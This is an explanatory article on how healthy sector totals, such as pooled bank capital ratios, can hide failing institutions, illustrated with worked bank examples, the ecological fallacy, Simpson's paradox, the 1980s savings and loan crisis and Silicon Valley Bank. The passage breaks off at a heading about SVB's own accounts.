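# How aggregate statistics conceal failures at individual institutions

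## What does it mean for a total to hide a failing institution?

Governments, regulators and trade bodies often describe a whole sector with a single figure, called an aggregate, such as the average capital of a country's banks or the national death rate after an operation. An aggregate can be accurate and look healthy while one or more institutions are failing, because strong results at some institutions offset weak results at others. The problem is old in banking and health care, and it now also arises in the safety reporting of companies that develop advanced AI, where some public reports pool or anonymise their findings.

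An invented sector of five banks shows how a total can hide a failing institution. The law requires each bank to hold capital of at least 8% of its assets. Amounts are in millions.

| Bank | Assets | Capital | Capital ratio | At or above 8%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 65 | 13% | Yes |
| B | 300 | 36 | 12% | Yes |
| C | 100 | 11 | 11% | Yes |
| D | 60 | 3 | 5% | No |
| E | 40 | 1 | 2.5% | No |
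| All five | 1,000 | 116 | 11.6% | Yes |

Together the five banks hold 116 of capital against 1,000 of assets, a ratio of 11.6%, comfortably above the minimum. Yet banks D and E are both in breach of the law. The 11.6% is correct, but a customer of bank E who saw only that figure could not tell that the bank was in breach.

### The terms, read from the table

Capital is the difference between what a bank owns and what it owes. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Capital Requirements* (2026), a primer for the US Congress, explains that when borrowers default and the bank's assets lose value, the owners' capital absorbs the loss before depositors do. The *capital ratio* is capital divided by assets. Suppose a recession takes 3% off the value of every bank's assets. Bank A loses 15 and still has 50 of capital. Bank E loses 1.2, more than its capital of 1, and becomes insolvent. The sector's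 ratio is then 8.9%, still above the minimum. Bank A's remaining 50 doesn't protect E's depositors, because A has no duty to pay E's debts.

Real rules mostly use a slightly different ratio. The Basel framework, an international standard published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), requires total capital of at least 8% of risk-weighted assets, which count a risky loan more heavily than a safe government bond. The table divides by unweighted assets, so its figure is what US regulators call a leverage ratio. In both cases, the *threshold*, the minimum or maximum that an institution must meet, applies to each bank separately, and Basel requires banks to meet it at all times. Comparing the sector's 11.6% with the 8% therefore does not show whether each bank meets the requirement.

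An *aggregate*, or total, is one figure that combines the results of many institutions, so the 1,000, the 116 and the 11.6% are all aggregates. The 11.6% is a *pooled ratio*, which is the sum of all numerators (capital) divided by the sum of all denominators (assets). The plain average of the five ratios is lower, at 8.7%, because it gives tiny E the same weight as A. That average is also above the minimum, so using it instead would not have revealed either failure.

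An institution's *shortfall* is the amount by which it misses its threshold, or zero if it meets or exceeds the threshold. Bank D needs 4.8 and holds 3, so its shortfall is 1.8. Bank E needs 3.2 and holds 1, so its shortfall is 2.2. In the sector's accounts, Bank A's surplus alone covers both shortfalls several times over.

The *reporting unit* is the level at which a figure is reported, such as a banking group or one bank within it, a hospital or one ward, or an AI company or one of its models. The choice of unit can hide a failure even in a table that looks fully itemised. Suppose one owner controls both C and D and reports them as a single group. If the two banks have no dealings with each other, the group has capital of 14 and assets of 160, a ratio of 8.75%, and the table no longer shows D's breach. Group reporting is ordinary practice and avoids counting the same capital twice. The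 International Monetary Fund's *Financial Soundness Indicators Compilation Guide* (2019), a manual for the national agencies that compile such statistics, recommends it for banks.

### The ecological fallacy

On 25 August 2026 the FDIC (2026), the federal agency that insures US bank deposits, reported that the 4,238 insured institutions had together earned $90.1 billion in the second quarter and that the industry maintained "strong capital and liquidity levels". Four days earlier, Sanneh (2026), in *Fifth bank fails in 2026 as drip of small-bank closures continues*, had reported the failure of Tioga-Franklin Savings Bank, at an expected cost to the deposit insurance fund of $5.5 million. The two reports are consistent because a failure of that size barely changes a total for more than four thousand institutions. The FDIC did track weak banks separately, and its list of problem banks had 47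 entries that quarter (S&P Global, 2026).

If a reader took the summary as evidence that a particular bank was strong, the mistake would be the reader's. Inferring a member's condition from the condition of its group is known as the ecological fallacy. The name dates from 1958, but the classic demonstration is Robinson's 1950 paper *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, which used the 1930 US census. About 10% of foreign-born people were illiterate, against 3% of native-born people, which gives a weak positive correlation of 0.118 between foreign birth and illiteracy. But when Robinson compared the country's nine census regions, those with more foreign-born residents had *less* illiteracy, and the correlation was −0.619. That can happen when immigrants settle in regions whose other residents are more literate than the national average.

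The size of a correlation between group averages can be as misleading as its sign. Using data from a single census, Robinson found that the correlation between race and illiteracy was 0.203 among individuals, 0.773 among states and 0.946 among the nine regions. *Bats, bugs, and babies* gives a more recent example with sixteen hypothetical individuals in four groups. The group averages of two variables have a correlation of 0.998, but the individual values show practically no correlation.

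Robinson's explanation also applies to the banks. A region's totals give the number of residents who are foreign-born and the number who are illiterate, but not the number who are both, so many different populations fit the same totals. Likewise, total capital of 116 and total assets of 1,000 fit the five banks in the table, but they also fit five banks with capital ratios of 11.6% each, or a sector in which E has no capital left and A has 66. The pooled ratio is the same in all three cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

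Robinson's result differs from the banking error in that it concerns the relation between two properties, such as birthplace and literacy. The banking error concerns the level of one property at one bank. Logicians have an older name for this error, the fallacy of division, and a table with two weak banks in it is enough to refute it, without any correlations. People commonly use "ecological fallacy" for both.

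### How the failure drops out

A published 11.6% looks the same whatever the reason for publishing nothing else. The reasons matter, because each calls for a different remedy.

Often an agency adds up two columns and divides, and nobody works out each bank's ratio or compares it with the minimum. The IMF warns compilers that well-capitalised banks can offset undercapitalised ones, so that the sector's ratio appears robust. Ordinary checks on data quality may do little to reveal the weak banks. The IMF would like every bank to report, but accepts gaps where small banks report late or not at all, provided that the missing data would not materially affect the aggregate. Under that test, a compiler could easily leave out bank E, the weakest bank in the country, which would raise the sector's ratio from 11.6% to 12.0%.

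In other cases someone has the individual figures but isn't allowed to release them. The IMF observes that authorities collect some of the data in confidence and that most countries restrict the publication of figures for single institutions. The reasons for these rules include fear of a bank run. A statistician who publishes only the total because of such a rule keeps D and E out of public view without having chosen to.

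Withholding is deliberate when a publisher has all five ratios, is free to publish them, and releases only the total because it looks better. The publisher might also choose a reporting unit that combines D with C. Outsiders can rarely establish this from the published number. They need evidence of what the publisher knew and what the rules allowed, such as an internal spreadsheet with all five ratios and no law against releasing it. Without such evidence, a charge of bad faith is a guess, even if depositors are harmed as much as they would be by deliberate withholding.

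The remedy depends on why the total hides the failure. If nobody has examined the total, someone needs to do the calculation for each institution. If a confidentiality rule prevents disclosure, legislators can change it, or statisticians can publish a figure that shows the spread without naming institutions. These remedies are not enough when the withholding is deliberate, and the usual answer is a duty to publish that the institution cannot waive. Real cases may mix these motives, since an industry can lobby for the rule that later forbids disclosure.

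### Who can see it

It helps to distinguish between the institutions, the regulator and the public, because a failure that is obvious to one can be hidden from another.

Bank E's managers know, or should know, E's ratio, but they don't know D's. Neither does bank A, which may be lending to both. The regulator usually has every bank's ratio. In April 2017 the IMF held a workshop on these statistics for 75 participants from 36 countries and seven international organisations, most of whom said that bank-by-bank supervisory data already existed. The public, including depositors, journalists and most legislators, has only what the regulator or the industry releases.

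It is therefore incomplete to say that a total hid a failure without saying whom it was hidden from. If the regulator has the individual ratios and acts on them, D and E may have to raise capital or close in an orderly way, and the secrecy may do their depositors little harm. If the regulator also works from the total, no outsider can intervene. The published total is the same in both cases, so the public cannot check whether the regulator is acting and has to trust that it is.

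The FDIC's problem list fell from 47 banks to 39 in the third quarter of 2026, according to Protos' *US banks face $486 billion in unrealized losses* (2026). The count shows that fewer banks are in trouble, but depositors cannot tell from it whether their own bank is one of the 39.

Supervisors and depositors may also learn of a bank's trouble at different times. According to Freedom Bunker's *FDIC Shutters $6BN Indiana Lender In Biggest Bank Failure In Two Years* (2026), a secondhand account that deserves some caution, United Fidelity Bank reported $16.7 million of seriously overdue or otherwise non-performing loans at the end of June 2026 and $2.16 billion three months later. The bank's federal supervisor issued a directive against it on 17 September, before the bank had filed the second figure. If the account is right, the supervisor knew of the trouble before depositors could have read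 about it in the bank's filings, and even a separate figure for the bank was no protection in June, because that figure looked fine.

### When the total is the right figure

The pooled ratio is still a good statistic for questions about the whole sector, such as whether banks as a group are building up capital or running it down, how they compare with banks abroad, and whether they could absorb the losses of a recession. The IMF recommends sector figures for these purposes, and for helping authorities judge when to tighten or relax rules that apply to all banks. Large banks should dominate such a figure because they do most of the lending. Banks D and E together own a tenth of the sector's assets, so the economy would keep most of its banking if it lost both.

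Epidemiologists have warned one another against taking Robinson's lesson too far. *The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables* describes a widespread belief that findings about individuals are inherently more truthful than findings about groups. That is true for questions about individuals, but a question about a group may need a group figure.

*Towards a macroprudential framework for financial supervision and regulation?* (Borio, 2003) distinguishes two approaches to bank supervision. A macroprudential approach tries to limit distress across the whole financial system, because such distress reduces economic output. A microprudential approach tries to limit distress at each institution, to protect its depositors and investors. Borio compares banks to securities in a portfolio. The first approach aims to limit very large losses on the portfolio as a whole, while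 the second aims to limit them equally on every security. He also argues that supervisors who try to prevent every failure may overprotect banks and weaken their incentive to control risk. On that view, the failure of bank E might be tolerable, provided that a deposit protection scheme covers its more vulnerable customers. This is a reason to let some banks fail, but it does not show that 11.6% describes the position of E's depositors.

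A total is the wrong figure for judging whether *every* depositor, patient or user is protected, because people keep their savings at a particular bank, have an operation at a particular hospital and use a particular company's AI model. The relevant figures are the lowest ratio in the table, 2.5%, and the number of banks below the threshold, two out of five.

Even as a measure of the system's stability, the pooled ratio is incomplete. It doesn't show which banks have lent to each other, and if A has lent heavily to E, A loses money if E fails. The IMF gives this danger of contagion as a reason to publish measures of how much banks differ alongside the total. Borio adds that a system can be unsafe even if every bank passes. Each of the five banks may sensibly sell assets when risk rises, but if they all sell at once, prices fall and every bank is worse off.

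## How can a sector pass a test that some of its members fail?

A pooled ratio is a weighted average, so a high ratio at one bank can make up for a low one at another. Each bank's ratio is weighted by its share of the sector's assets. In the table of five banks, Bank A owns half of the assets, so its ratio of 13% contributes 6.5 percentage points to the sector's 11.6%. Bank B contributes 3.6 points, C 1.1, D 0.3 and E 0.1.

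Large members therefore have the most influence on the sector's ratio. If D and E lost all their capital, that ratio would fall from 11.6% to 11.2%, and bank A could offset the drop by raising its own ratio from 13% to 13.8%. Any pooled ratio is an average of its members' ratios, weighted by their denominators. A national death rate after an operation weights each hospital by the number of operations it performs, so the busiest hospitals largely determine the rate.

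Other summary figures weight the banks differently, and each gives a different guarantee when it comes out at 8% or more.

| Summary figure | The five banks as they stand | If D and E lose all their capital | What a value of 8% or more guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled ratio | 11.6% | 11.2% | At least one bank passes |
| Simple mean | 8.7% | 7.2% | At least one bank passes |
| Median | 11% | 11% | At least three of the five pass |
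| Minimum | 2.5% | 0% | Every bank passes |

The simple mean falls more than the pooled ratio when small banks weaken, but it also rises more when a small bank is unusually strong. Adding a sixth bank with assets of 1 and capital of 0.5 raises the mean from 8.7% to 15.6%, while the pooled ratio stays at 11.6%. The median, which is the middle value when the ratios are ranked, is less affected by such outliers, but for the same reason it stays at 11% however low the ratios at D and E fall.

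A pooled ratio of 8% or more guarantees only that at least one bank passes, because if every bank were below 8%, no weighted average of their ratios could reach 8%. Checking whether all the banks pass requires the lowest individual ratio, though that doesn't show how many banks fail or how much capital they lack.

### Netting surpluses against shortfalls

The same problem appears when the figures are amounts of money. The five banks together must hold 80 of capital and actually hold 116, a surplus of 36. Banks A, B and C have surpluses of 25, 12 and 3, which total 40, while D and E have shortfalls that total 4. The sector's surplus is the first total minus the second, a subtraction that accountants call netting.

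A general rule lies behind the example. For each bank, take the capital it must hold and subtract the capital it holds. A positive result is a shortfall, and a negative result is a surplus. Then:

sum of max(0, required − held) ≥ max(0, total required − total held)

The left side adds up the individual shortfalls and counts each surplus as zero. The right side subtracts the total held from the total required, so surpluses offset shortfalls, and counts a negative result as zero. Replacing a negative number with zero can only raise a sum, so the left side is at least as large as total required minus total held. It is also at least zero, because it contains no negative numbers. The right side is the greater of these two amounts, so the left side is at least as large as the right.

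The gap between the two sides is the *hidden shortfall*, the part of the individual shortfalls that other banks' surpluses cancel out. It always equals the sum of the shortfalls or the sum of the surpluses, whichever is smaller. In the table, the shortfalls sum to 4.0 and the surpluses to 40, so the hidden shortfall is the full 4.0. It is zero if every bank falls short or every bank passes.

The sector total can also understate shortfalls when the sector fails the test. Suppose bank A loses 40 of its 65 in capital and borrows to replace the lost money, so its assets stay at 500. The sector's ratio drops to 7.6%, which leaves it 4 short of the requirement. But A alone is now 15 short, and the shortfalls at A, D and E add up to 19. A government that set aside 4 to cover them would need another 15, unless it could take that money from B and C.

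The ECB's *The composition and quality of bank capital* (2009) has the figures for both calculations on real banks. At the end of 2008, 15 large banking groups in the euro area held a total of €361 billion of Tier 1 capital, which absorbs losses while a bank is still operating. Their risk-weighted assets were €4,040 billion, so their pooled ratio was 8.9%. The legal minimum was far lower, but investors at the time often looked for 10%. Subtracting the groups' total capital from 10% of their risk-weighted assets gives a shortfall of about €43 billion. The ECB simulated the need using individual banks' balance sheets and got €47 billion.

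The €4 billion difference has the sign that the inequality predicts, but it does not cleanly measure hidden shortfall, because the simulation covered 16 groups and counted capital that banks raised after the end of the year. A small difference is also plausible when the pooled ratio is well below the benchmark, since the groups above the benchmark may have little surplus to offset the others' shortfalls. The pooled calculation would have shown no shortfall against the much lower legal minimum, whatever the condition of the weakest group.

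The inequality also holds when each bank has its own threshold, which is common in practice. Bentzien (2026), in *EZB*, reported that the 108 large banks under the ECB's direct supervision had average total capital of 20.1% of risk-weighted assets in the second quarter of 2026. Their capital averaged 5.8% of unweighted assets. The ECB nevertheless set binding extra requirements on the second ratio for 14 of the banks, to counter the risk of excessive borrowing. No single minimum therefore applies to all 108, though the extra requirements do not mean that the 14 were in breach.

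When banks have different requirements, a reader who sees the sector's lowest ratio can still miss a failure. Take two banks with assets of 100 each. The first must hold 6 in capital and holds 5, and the second must hold 3 and holds 7. The average requirement is 4.5% and the lowest ratio is 5%, so both banks appear to pass, but the first is 1 short. Finding the shortfall requires comparing each bank with its own requirement before combining the figures.

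### How much can a healthy ratio hide?

Little is wrong in the five-bank example, since D and E own only a tenth of the assets. A pooled ratio can hide much bigger problems, and it is easy to calculate how large they can be.

Let R be the sector's pooled ratio and t the threshold, with R above t. Suppose every bank's ratio lies between a lowest possible value L, below t, and a highest possible value U. These assumptions limit both the share of assets at failing banks and the amount of capital those banks lack.

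For the share of assets, imagine that the failing banks miss the threshold by a hair, so that they pull the average down as little as possible. Imagine also that all the other banks are at U and pull it up as much as possible. If the failing banks own a share w of the assets, the sector's ratio is then almost exactly wt + (1 − w)U. Setting this equal to R and solving for w gives the limit:

(U − R) / (U − t)

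With U = 20%, R = 12% and t = 8%, the limit is two thirds. Banks with nearly two thirds of the sector's assets could fall below an 8% minimum while the sector as a whole reported 12%. Each would miss the minimum only narrowly, however, so their combined capital shortfall would be tiny.

The amount of missing capital is greatest in a different sector, one in which the failing banks are as weak as possible. If they are all at L and the rest are at U, the failing banks own a share (U − R)/(U − L) of the assets, and each lacks t − L per unit of assets. The greatest hidden shortfall, as a fraction of the sector's assets, is therefore:

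(t − L)(U − R) / (U − L)

No other arrangement gives a larger shortfall. A bank with ratio r has a shortfall of t − r per unit of assets if r is below t, and none otherwise. For ratios between L and U, this shortfall is never above the straight line (t − L)(U − r)/(U − L), which falls from t − L at r = L to zero at r = U. Averaging the line's height over all the banks, weighted by assets, replaces r with R and gives the formula. The sector's overall surplus hides all of this shortfall.

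With L = 0 and the other values as before, the greatest hidden shortfall is 3.2% of the sector's assets. Banks with two fifths of the assets would have no capital, and the rest would have capital equal to 20% of their assets. In a sector with assets of 1,000, the law would require 80 of capital in total, and 32 of that could be missing. If supervisors let insolvent banks stay open, L can fall below zero and the greatest hidden shortfall rises further.

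Both limits depend heavily on U, the ratio of the strongest banks. Strong banks offset weak ones in the pooled ratio, and the lower U is, the less weakness they can offset. In the five-bank table the ratios run from 2.5% to 13%. A reader who knew that range and the pooled 11.6% could work out that failing banks own at most 28% of the assets and lack at most 7.3 of capital. The true figures are 10% and 4.0. Without the range, the reader would have to allow for ratios as high as 100%, which are possible in principle, and a pooled 12% would then be compatible with breaches at banks that own 95% of the assets.

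Real sectors seldom come near these theoretical limits, because doing so would require a sharp split between very strong and failing banks. The *number* of failing banks has no similar limit, because one large bank could lift the pooled ratio above the threshold even if every other bank in the country failed the test.

### When one bank's surplus can cover another's shortfall

Netting one member's surplus against another's shortfall is sometimes right. A bank with 200 branches doesn't need separate capital for each, since the branches are parts of one company and its capital can absorb losses at any of them. But the surplus must be available to the member in need, legally and in practice. The member holding it must be bound by a duty or an enforceable promise to hand it over, and must be able to do so in time without falling below its own threshold.

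Suppose bank C guaranteed bank D in a binding contract. C has a surplus of 3 and D lacks 1.8, so C could cover D's shortfall and still meet its own minimum, and a combined figure for the two would be fair. C could not also cover E's shortfall, because D and E together lack 4.0. Members of a whole sector can make such guarantees, as some New York banks did when they accepted joint liability in nineteenth-century panics. Without such an arrangement, common ownership or membership of the same industry is little evidence that one bank's surplus would cover another's shortfall.

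Outside banking, whether one institution's strength can make up for another's weakness depends on what is being measured. Spare beds at one hospital can serve another hospital's patients if ambulances can reach both, but a low death rate at one hospital doesn't help patients at another. A combined death rate therefore doesn't show whether each hospital is safe.

Even surpluses that banks could lend in good times tend to shrink when other banks need them. In the earlier example of a recession that takes 3% off the value of every bank's assets, the combined surpluses of A, B and C fall from 40 to 15.2, while the combined shortfalls of D and E rise from 4 to 6.8. The sector as a whole still has more capital than it needs, but the strong banks have lost most of their surplus and have good reason to keep the rest.

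Brownlees and Engle (2017), in *SRISK*, built this concern into a measure of how much capital financial firms would lack in a crisis. They define a crisis as a fall of more than 10% in the stock market within a month. For each firm they take the book value of its debt, the market value of its shares and an estimate of how much of that share value the crisis would destroy. They assume that the firm can't renegotiate its debt during the crisis and that it needs equity equal to 8% of debt and equity combined. The expected shortfall is then:

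SRISK = 8% × debt − 92% × equity × (1 − expected loss on equity)

A firm with debt of 90 and equity of 10 looks sound today, because it needs equity of only 8. A crisis that destroyed 40% of its equity would leave it with 6 when it needed 7.68, so its SRISK is 1.68. A second firm, with debt of 70 and equity of 30, would still have 10.96 more than it needed after the same percentage loss. Together the two firms would have a surplus of 9.28, but the system-wide SRISK is still 1.68, because Brownlees and Engle add up only the positive amounts. They argue that surplus capital is unlikely to move easily through mergers or loans during a crisis, so failing firms may not be able to draw on it. They interpret the sum as the amount a government would have to provide to bail out the system.

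Among large US financial firms from 2005 to 2012, SRISK indicated that the system's capital began to erode in July 2007. Total SRISK peaked after Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008. Firms' SRISK before the crisis also helped to predict which of them would receive capital from the Federal Reserve. This supports the estimates for individual firms, but it does not test the decision to leave surpluses out of the total. That decision assumes that surplus capital cannot move to firms with shortfalls during a crisis, which is plausible but may not hold completely. The government's bill would equal total SRISK if no surplus could move and the netted total if all of it could, so it may lie between the two.

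SRISK also nets surpluses against shortfalls across possible outcomes for a single firm. The formula averages a firm's results over different crises before the system-wide sum drops the surpluses. Suppose a firm would have a shortfall of 3 in one crisis and a surplus of 5 in another, equally likely one. Its average result is a surplus of 1, so it adds nothing to the sum, although a government would have to provide 3 in half of the cases. The inequality for banks applies here too, with crises in place of banks, so SRISK is too low.

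### Averages and shortfalls side by side

The Basel Committee's *Basel III Monitoring Report* (2026) shows how a publisher can supplement a sector average. The Committee, whose members include central banks and bank supervisors, writes the Basel framework. Twice a year it reports average ratios for a sample of banks and, in the same table, the sum of the banks' individual capital shortfalls.

The latest edition came out on 23 September 2026, with data for the end of 2025. Alves (2026), in *Basileia III*, reported that large international banks had an average ratio of 13.9% for common equity Tier 1 (CET1), the highest-quality form of capital, the same as in June 2025. Those banks had a combined shortfall of €1.2 billion, up from €0.9 billion. Offsetting some banks' shortfalls with other banks' surpluses would have given a shortfall of zero on both dates, because the group has far more capital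 than the rules require.

The shortfall of €1.2 billion is too small to show up in the average. In the March edition, a constant sample of large banks had €3,029 billion of CET1 capital and a ratio of 14.1%. The Committee prints the ratio to one decimal place, and a change of 0.1 percentage points was equivalent to about €21 billion of capital. The shortfall could therefore have been several times larger without changing the printed ratio.

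The shortfall, however, is measured against the final Basel rules, which take full effect in 2028, and against a target that includes safety buffers on top of the minimum. The March edition, with data for June 2025, gave the large banks a shortfall of €0.8 billion on that basis and none under the current rules. The whole shortfall was in Tier 2, a lower-quality kind of capital than CET1, which is a second reason the average CET1 ratio did not reveal it.

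The sum also doesn't show how many banks fall short or which ones. A shortfall of €1.2 billion could come from one bank or ten. Banks and their national supervisors supply the data voluntarily and in confidence, and coverage of smaller banks is lower and varies by country, so a weak bank may be missing from the sample. In the latest edition, however, Alves reported that every bank in the sample was above the 100% minimum on both liquidity ratios. The averages of 136.6% and 123.3% could not have established this on their own.

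A correction at a single bank can also completely change a sum of shortfalls, because the sum picks up problems at individual banks. An earlier BIS edition reported that no bank in the sample had a regulatory capital shortfall at the end of 2024. The March 2026 edition put the shortfall for that date at €2.4 billion under the final rules. The Committee explains that banks resubmit data for earlier periods to improve quality and enlarge the sample. Between the two editions, the large banks' average ratio of capital to unweighted assets moved only from 6.2% to 6.1%.

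The March edition is also inconsistent about how far the largest banks fall short of the debt and capital they must have available to absorb losses if they fail. Its table gives a combined shortfall of €24.6 billion under the current Basel rules and €3.2 billion under the final ones, but the accompanying text gives €3.2 billion as the shortfall under the current rules. Until the Committee clears this up, neither figure is safe to quote for the current rules.

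Forecasts of the effect of new rules show the same contrast between the average ratio and the total shortfall. In a release that Mondo Visione republished, the European Banking Authority (EBA) projected an average CET1 ratio of about 15.3% for EU banks once the final rules apply in full, slightly lower than before. The projected shortfall was zero until 2030, €424.8 million in that year and €12.7 billion once a limit called the output floor takes full effect. The floor restricts how far banks can reduce their risk-weighted assets by using their own models, and the EBA expected it to constrain 33 institutions, up from 2. These projections assume that banks do not adjust their balance sheets, although they have years to do so.

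### A total that improves while every member gets worse

Comparing totals over time adds another problem, because the banks' weights can change as well as their ratios. Suppose a sector has two banks, one strong and one weak, and the minimum is again 8%.

| | Assets, year 1 | Capital, year 1 | Ratio, year 1 | Assets, year 2 | Capital, year 2 | Ratio, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong bank | 400 | 64 | 16% | 800 | 120 | 15% |
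| Weak bank | 600 | 54 | 9% | 200 | 14 | 7% |
| Both | 1,000 | 118 | 11.8% | 1,000 | 134 | 13.4% |

Both banks' ratios fell, and the weak bank dropped below the minimum. Yet the sector's ratio rose from 11.8% to 13.4%, because most of the weak bank's business moved to the strong one. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. If the banks' weights had stayed the same as in year 1, the sector's ratio would have fallen from 11.8% to 10.2%.

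The 13.4% figure is still correct. More of the sector's business is now at a well-capitalised bank, which may be an improvement for the economy as a whole. But the figure is not evidence that banks have become stronger, or that the weak bank's remaining customers are safer than a year ago.

Failures can improve an aggregate figure in a similar way. If banks D and E in the original table closed and their assets left the sector, the sector's pooled ratio would rise from 11.6% to 12.4%, although none of the three remaining banks had added any capital.

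The Basel Committee limits this effect by publishing some results for a constant sample, so that banks entering or leaving the data do not change the trend. For June 2025, the average CET1 ratio was 13.9% for all the large banks that reported and 14.1% for the constant sample. The latest edition shows the influence of a changing sample more clearly. The estimated effect of the final rules on large banks' minimum Tier 1 requirements rose from 1.7% to 2.2% in six months, and according to Alves, the Committee attributed most of the rise to a larger sample. But a constant sample would not have prevented the reversal in the example above, which came entirely from a change in the sizes of two banks that were present in both years.

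## Which failures did healthy sector totals hide?

Savings and loan associations in the United States reported a combined profit in the mid-1980s while about a fifth of them were insolvent. In February 2023 the FDIC reported strong capital ratios for US banks, and Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) collapsed the following month. Universities in England still expect a combined surplus for 2026–27, although nearly half of them may run deficits. In each case the total hid some of the trouble, but people also missed or tolerated it for other reasons.

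### Savings and loan associations in the 1980s

Savings and loan associations, also called S&Ls or thrifts, took deposits and lent most of the money as home mortgages. In 1980 the Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation (FSLIC) insured deposits at about 4,000 of them. FSLIC belonged to the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, which also regulated the industry. Most S&L mortgages had fixed rates, so when market interest rates rose sharply, the associations had to pay depositors more than their old mortgages earned.

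The savings and loan industry lost $4.6 billion in 1981 and $4.1 billion in 1982. Interest rates then fell, and the industry's combined income was positive for the next four years. The table shows yearly figures, in billions of dollars, from *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, a chapter in the FDIC's history of the 1980s.

| Year | Industry net income | Industry tangible capital | Insolvent S&Ls | Their share of industry assets |
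|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | −4.1 | 4 | 415 | 32% |
| 1983 | 1.9 | 4 | 515 | 35% |
| 1984 | 1.0 | 3 | 695 | 37% |
| 1985 | 3.7 | 8 | 705 | 34% |
| 1986 | 0.1 | 14 | 672 | 30% |
| 1987 | −7.8 | 9 | 672 | 28% |

The income column alone shows a recovery from 1983 to 1985, but the number of insolvent associations rose from 415 to 705 over the same years. An association counts as insolvent here if its tangible capital, which excludes goodwill and other intangible assets, was below zero.

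The capital column was less reassuring, with the industry's tangible capital falling from 5.3% of assets in 1980 to at most 1.2% between 1982 and 1987. Even this total greatly understated the problem, because the capital of solvent associations offset the shortfall at insolvent ones. A national commission that later studied the crisis assumed that the liabilities of the associations insolvent at the end of 1982 exceeded their tangible assets by 10%. Those associations had assets of $220 billion, so with a threshold of zero, the hidden shortfall was about $22 billion. The industry's total was still $4 billion, so the solvent associations must have had about $26 billion in capital. These estimates are only a rough guide, because the 10% is a round assumption.

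Profits and losses offset each other in the same way. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Confronting the Savings and Loan Industry Crisis*, 669 thrifts, or 21% of the total, were losing money by the fourth quarter of 1985. Of these, 229 were also insolvent and were together losing $2.7 billion a year. The foundation put the industry's net income for 1985 at $2.8 billion, somewhat below the FDIC's figure. By these figures, all the other thrifts together earned roughly $5.5 billion, and the losses at the 229 offset about half of that. The comparison is approximate because it sets one quarter's rate of loss against a full year's income.

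Another 220 thrifts were insolvent but still reported profits, so a list of loss-making thrifts would have missed them. The industry's profits were also of poor quality. The Heritage Foundation noted that 39% of pre-tax income came from outside normal operations, mainly from selling assets, while the value of repossessed property held by thrifts rose from $4.3 billion to $9.8 billion in a year.

#### Why the individual accounts looked better than they should have

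The Bank Board's accounting rules made weak associations look solvent, so publishing every association's accounts would not have solved the problem. At the end of 1984, only 71 associations, with assets of $14.8 billion, were insolvent under those rules, while 695, with assets of $360.2 billion, were insolvent when measured by tangible capital.

One rule, in force from September 1981, let an association spread a loss on the sale of a mortgage over ten years if the loss resulted from a change in interest rates, and count the unrecognised part as an asset. An association that sold a $100,000 mortgage for $80,000 could report a loss of $2,000 in the first year and carry the other $18,000 on its books as if it had value.

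The treatment of goodwill mattered more. Suppose a healthy association took over an insolvent one that owed depositors $100,000 and whose only asset was a $100,000 mortgage now worth $80,000. Even if the buyer paid nothing, it took on $20,000 more in debts than in assets. The rules let it record that $20,000 as an asset called goodwill.

The takeover could then produce profits on paper. The buyer counted the $20,000 discount on the mortgage as income, usually over about ten years. After a rule change in July 1982, it could write off the goodwill over up to 40 years. If it spread both amounts evenly, it would record $2,000 of income and $500 of expense each year, a profit of $1,500 a year for a decade from taking over an insolvent firm. Between June 1982 and December 1983, the industry's goodwill rose from $7.9 billion to $22 billion, and the higher figure equaled 67% of its capital under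 the Bank Board's rules.

Associations that lent to property developers could also report income that no borrower had paid. The FDIC gives the example of a developer who wants $1 million for two years, at 12% annual interest and a 4% fee. The association adds the $240,000 of interest and the $40,000 fee to the loan, which becomes $1.28 million, and pays itself out of the loan. It books the fee as current income, although it has received only its own money. Such fees made up nearly all the net income of the fastest-growing associations in 1983 and 1984. An association that kept growing could use new loans to hide those that were about to default.

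#### Who knew, and what followed

The Bank Board had each association's accounts but was poorly equipped to use them. It based enforcement on capital, which its own rules measured leniently. Until 1987, its examiners had no authority to classify loans by likelihood of repayment, and their reports sometimes reached supervisors months late.

The public knew that the S&L industry was divided. In September 1985 the Los Angeles Times (1985) described it as "awash in both profits and problems", and the research director of the industry's trade group told the paper he was still trying to make sense of the picture. S&Ls had already earned more in the first half of that year than in all of 1984, so people who wanted to be optimistic could point to the total.

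The total therefore made delay easier to defend, but the FDIC attributes the delay mainly to other causes. Many officials believed that the insolvencies existed only on paper and would disappear when interest rates fell. The Reagan administration opposed spending public money on the problem and did not want to alarm people by closing many associations at once. The FSLIC, which had reserves of $5.6 billion at the end of 1984, also lacked the money to close them.

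Insolvent associations stayed open, and many grew. They offered high interest rates to attract deposits, which raised costs for sound banks and thrifts nearby, and they invested in risky property projects. In 1987, unprofitable thrifts in Texas accounted for 62% of all losses nationwide. The commission estimated that closing the insolvent associations in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion. The final bill for the crisis was about $160 billion, of which taxpayers paid $132 billion. Some of the final bill came from associations that were still sound in 1983, so delay does not explain the whole increase, but the FDIC concluded that the government could have avoided much of the cost by acting early. Congress abolished the Bank Board and the FSLIC in 1989.

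### Silicon Valley Bank, March 2023

The FDIC's *Insured Institution Performance* was the agency's last report on the whole US banking industry before SVB failed. The 4,706 institutions it covered at the end of 2022 had earned $263.0 billion that year, less than in 2021 but above the pre-pandemic average. Their leverage ratio had risen to 8.98%, and the FDIC described capital ratios as strong. No bank failed in the fourth quarter.

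The report also contained a warning about losses on bonds that banks had bought when interest rates were low. Rising rates had reduced the bonds' market value. The losses were unrealised because the banks had not sold the bonds, but they totalled $620.4 billion across the industry, 10.1% less than in the previous quarter.

In February, the FDIC's chairman, Martin Gruenberg, said the report showed "continued positive results amid persistent economic uncertainty" (ABA Banking Journal, 2023). RegReport's *Risks rising for banks on interest rates and credit* (2023), dated 6 March, covered a speech in which he gave the industry's total unrealised losses and urged banks to watch the flow of deposits. Regulators closed SVB four days later. The FDIC had publicly identified the type of risk that brought SVB down, but an industry total could not show which banks were most exposed to it.

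#### What the bank's own accounts showed

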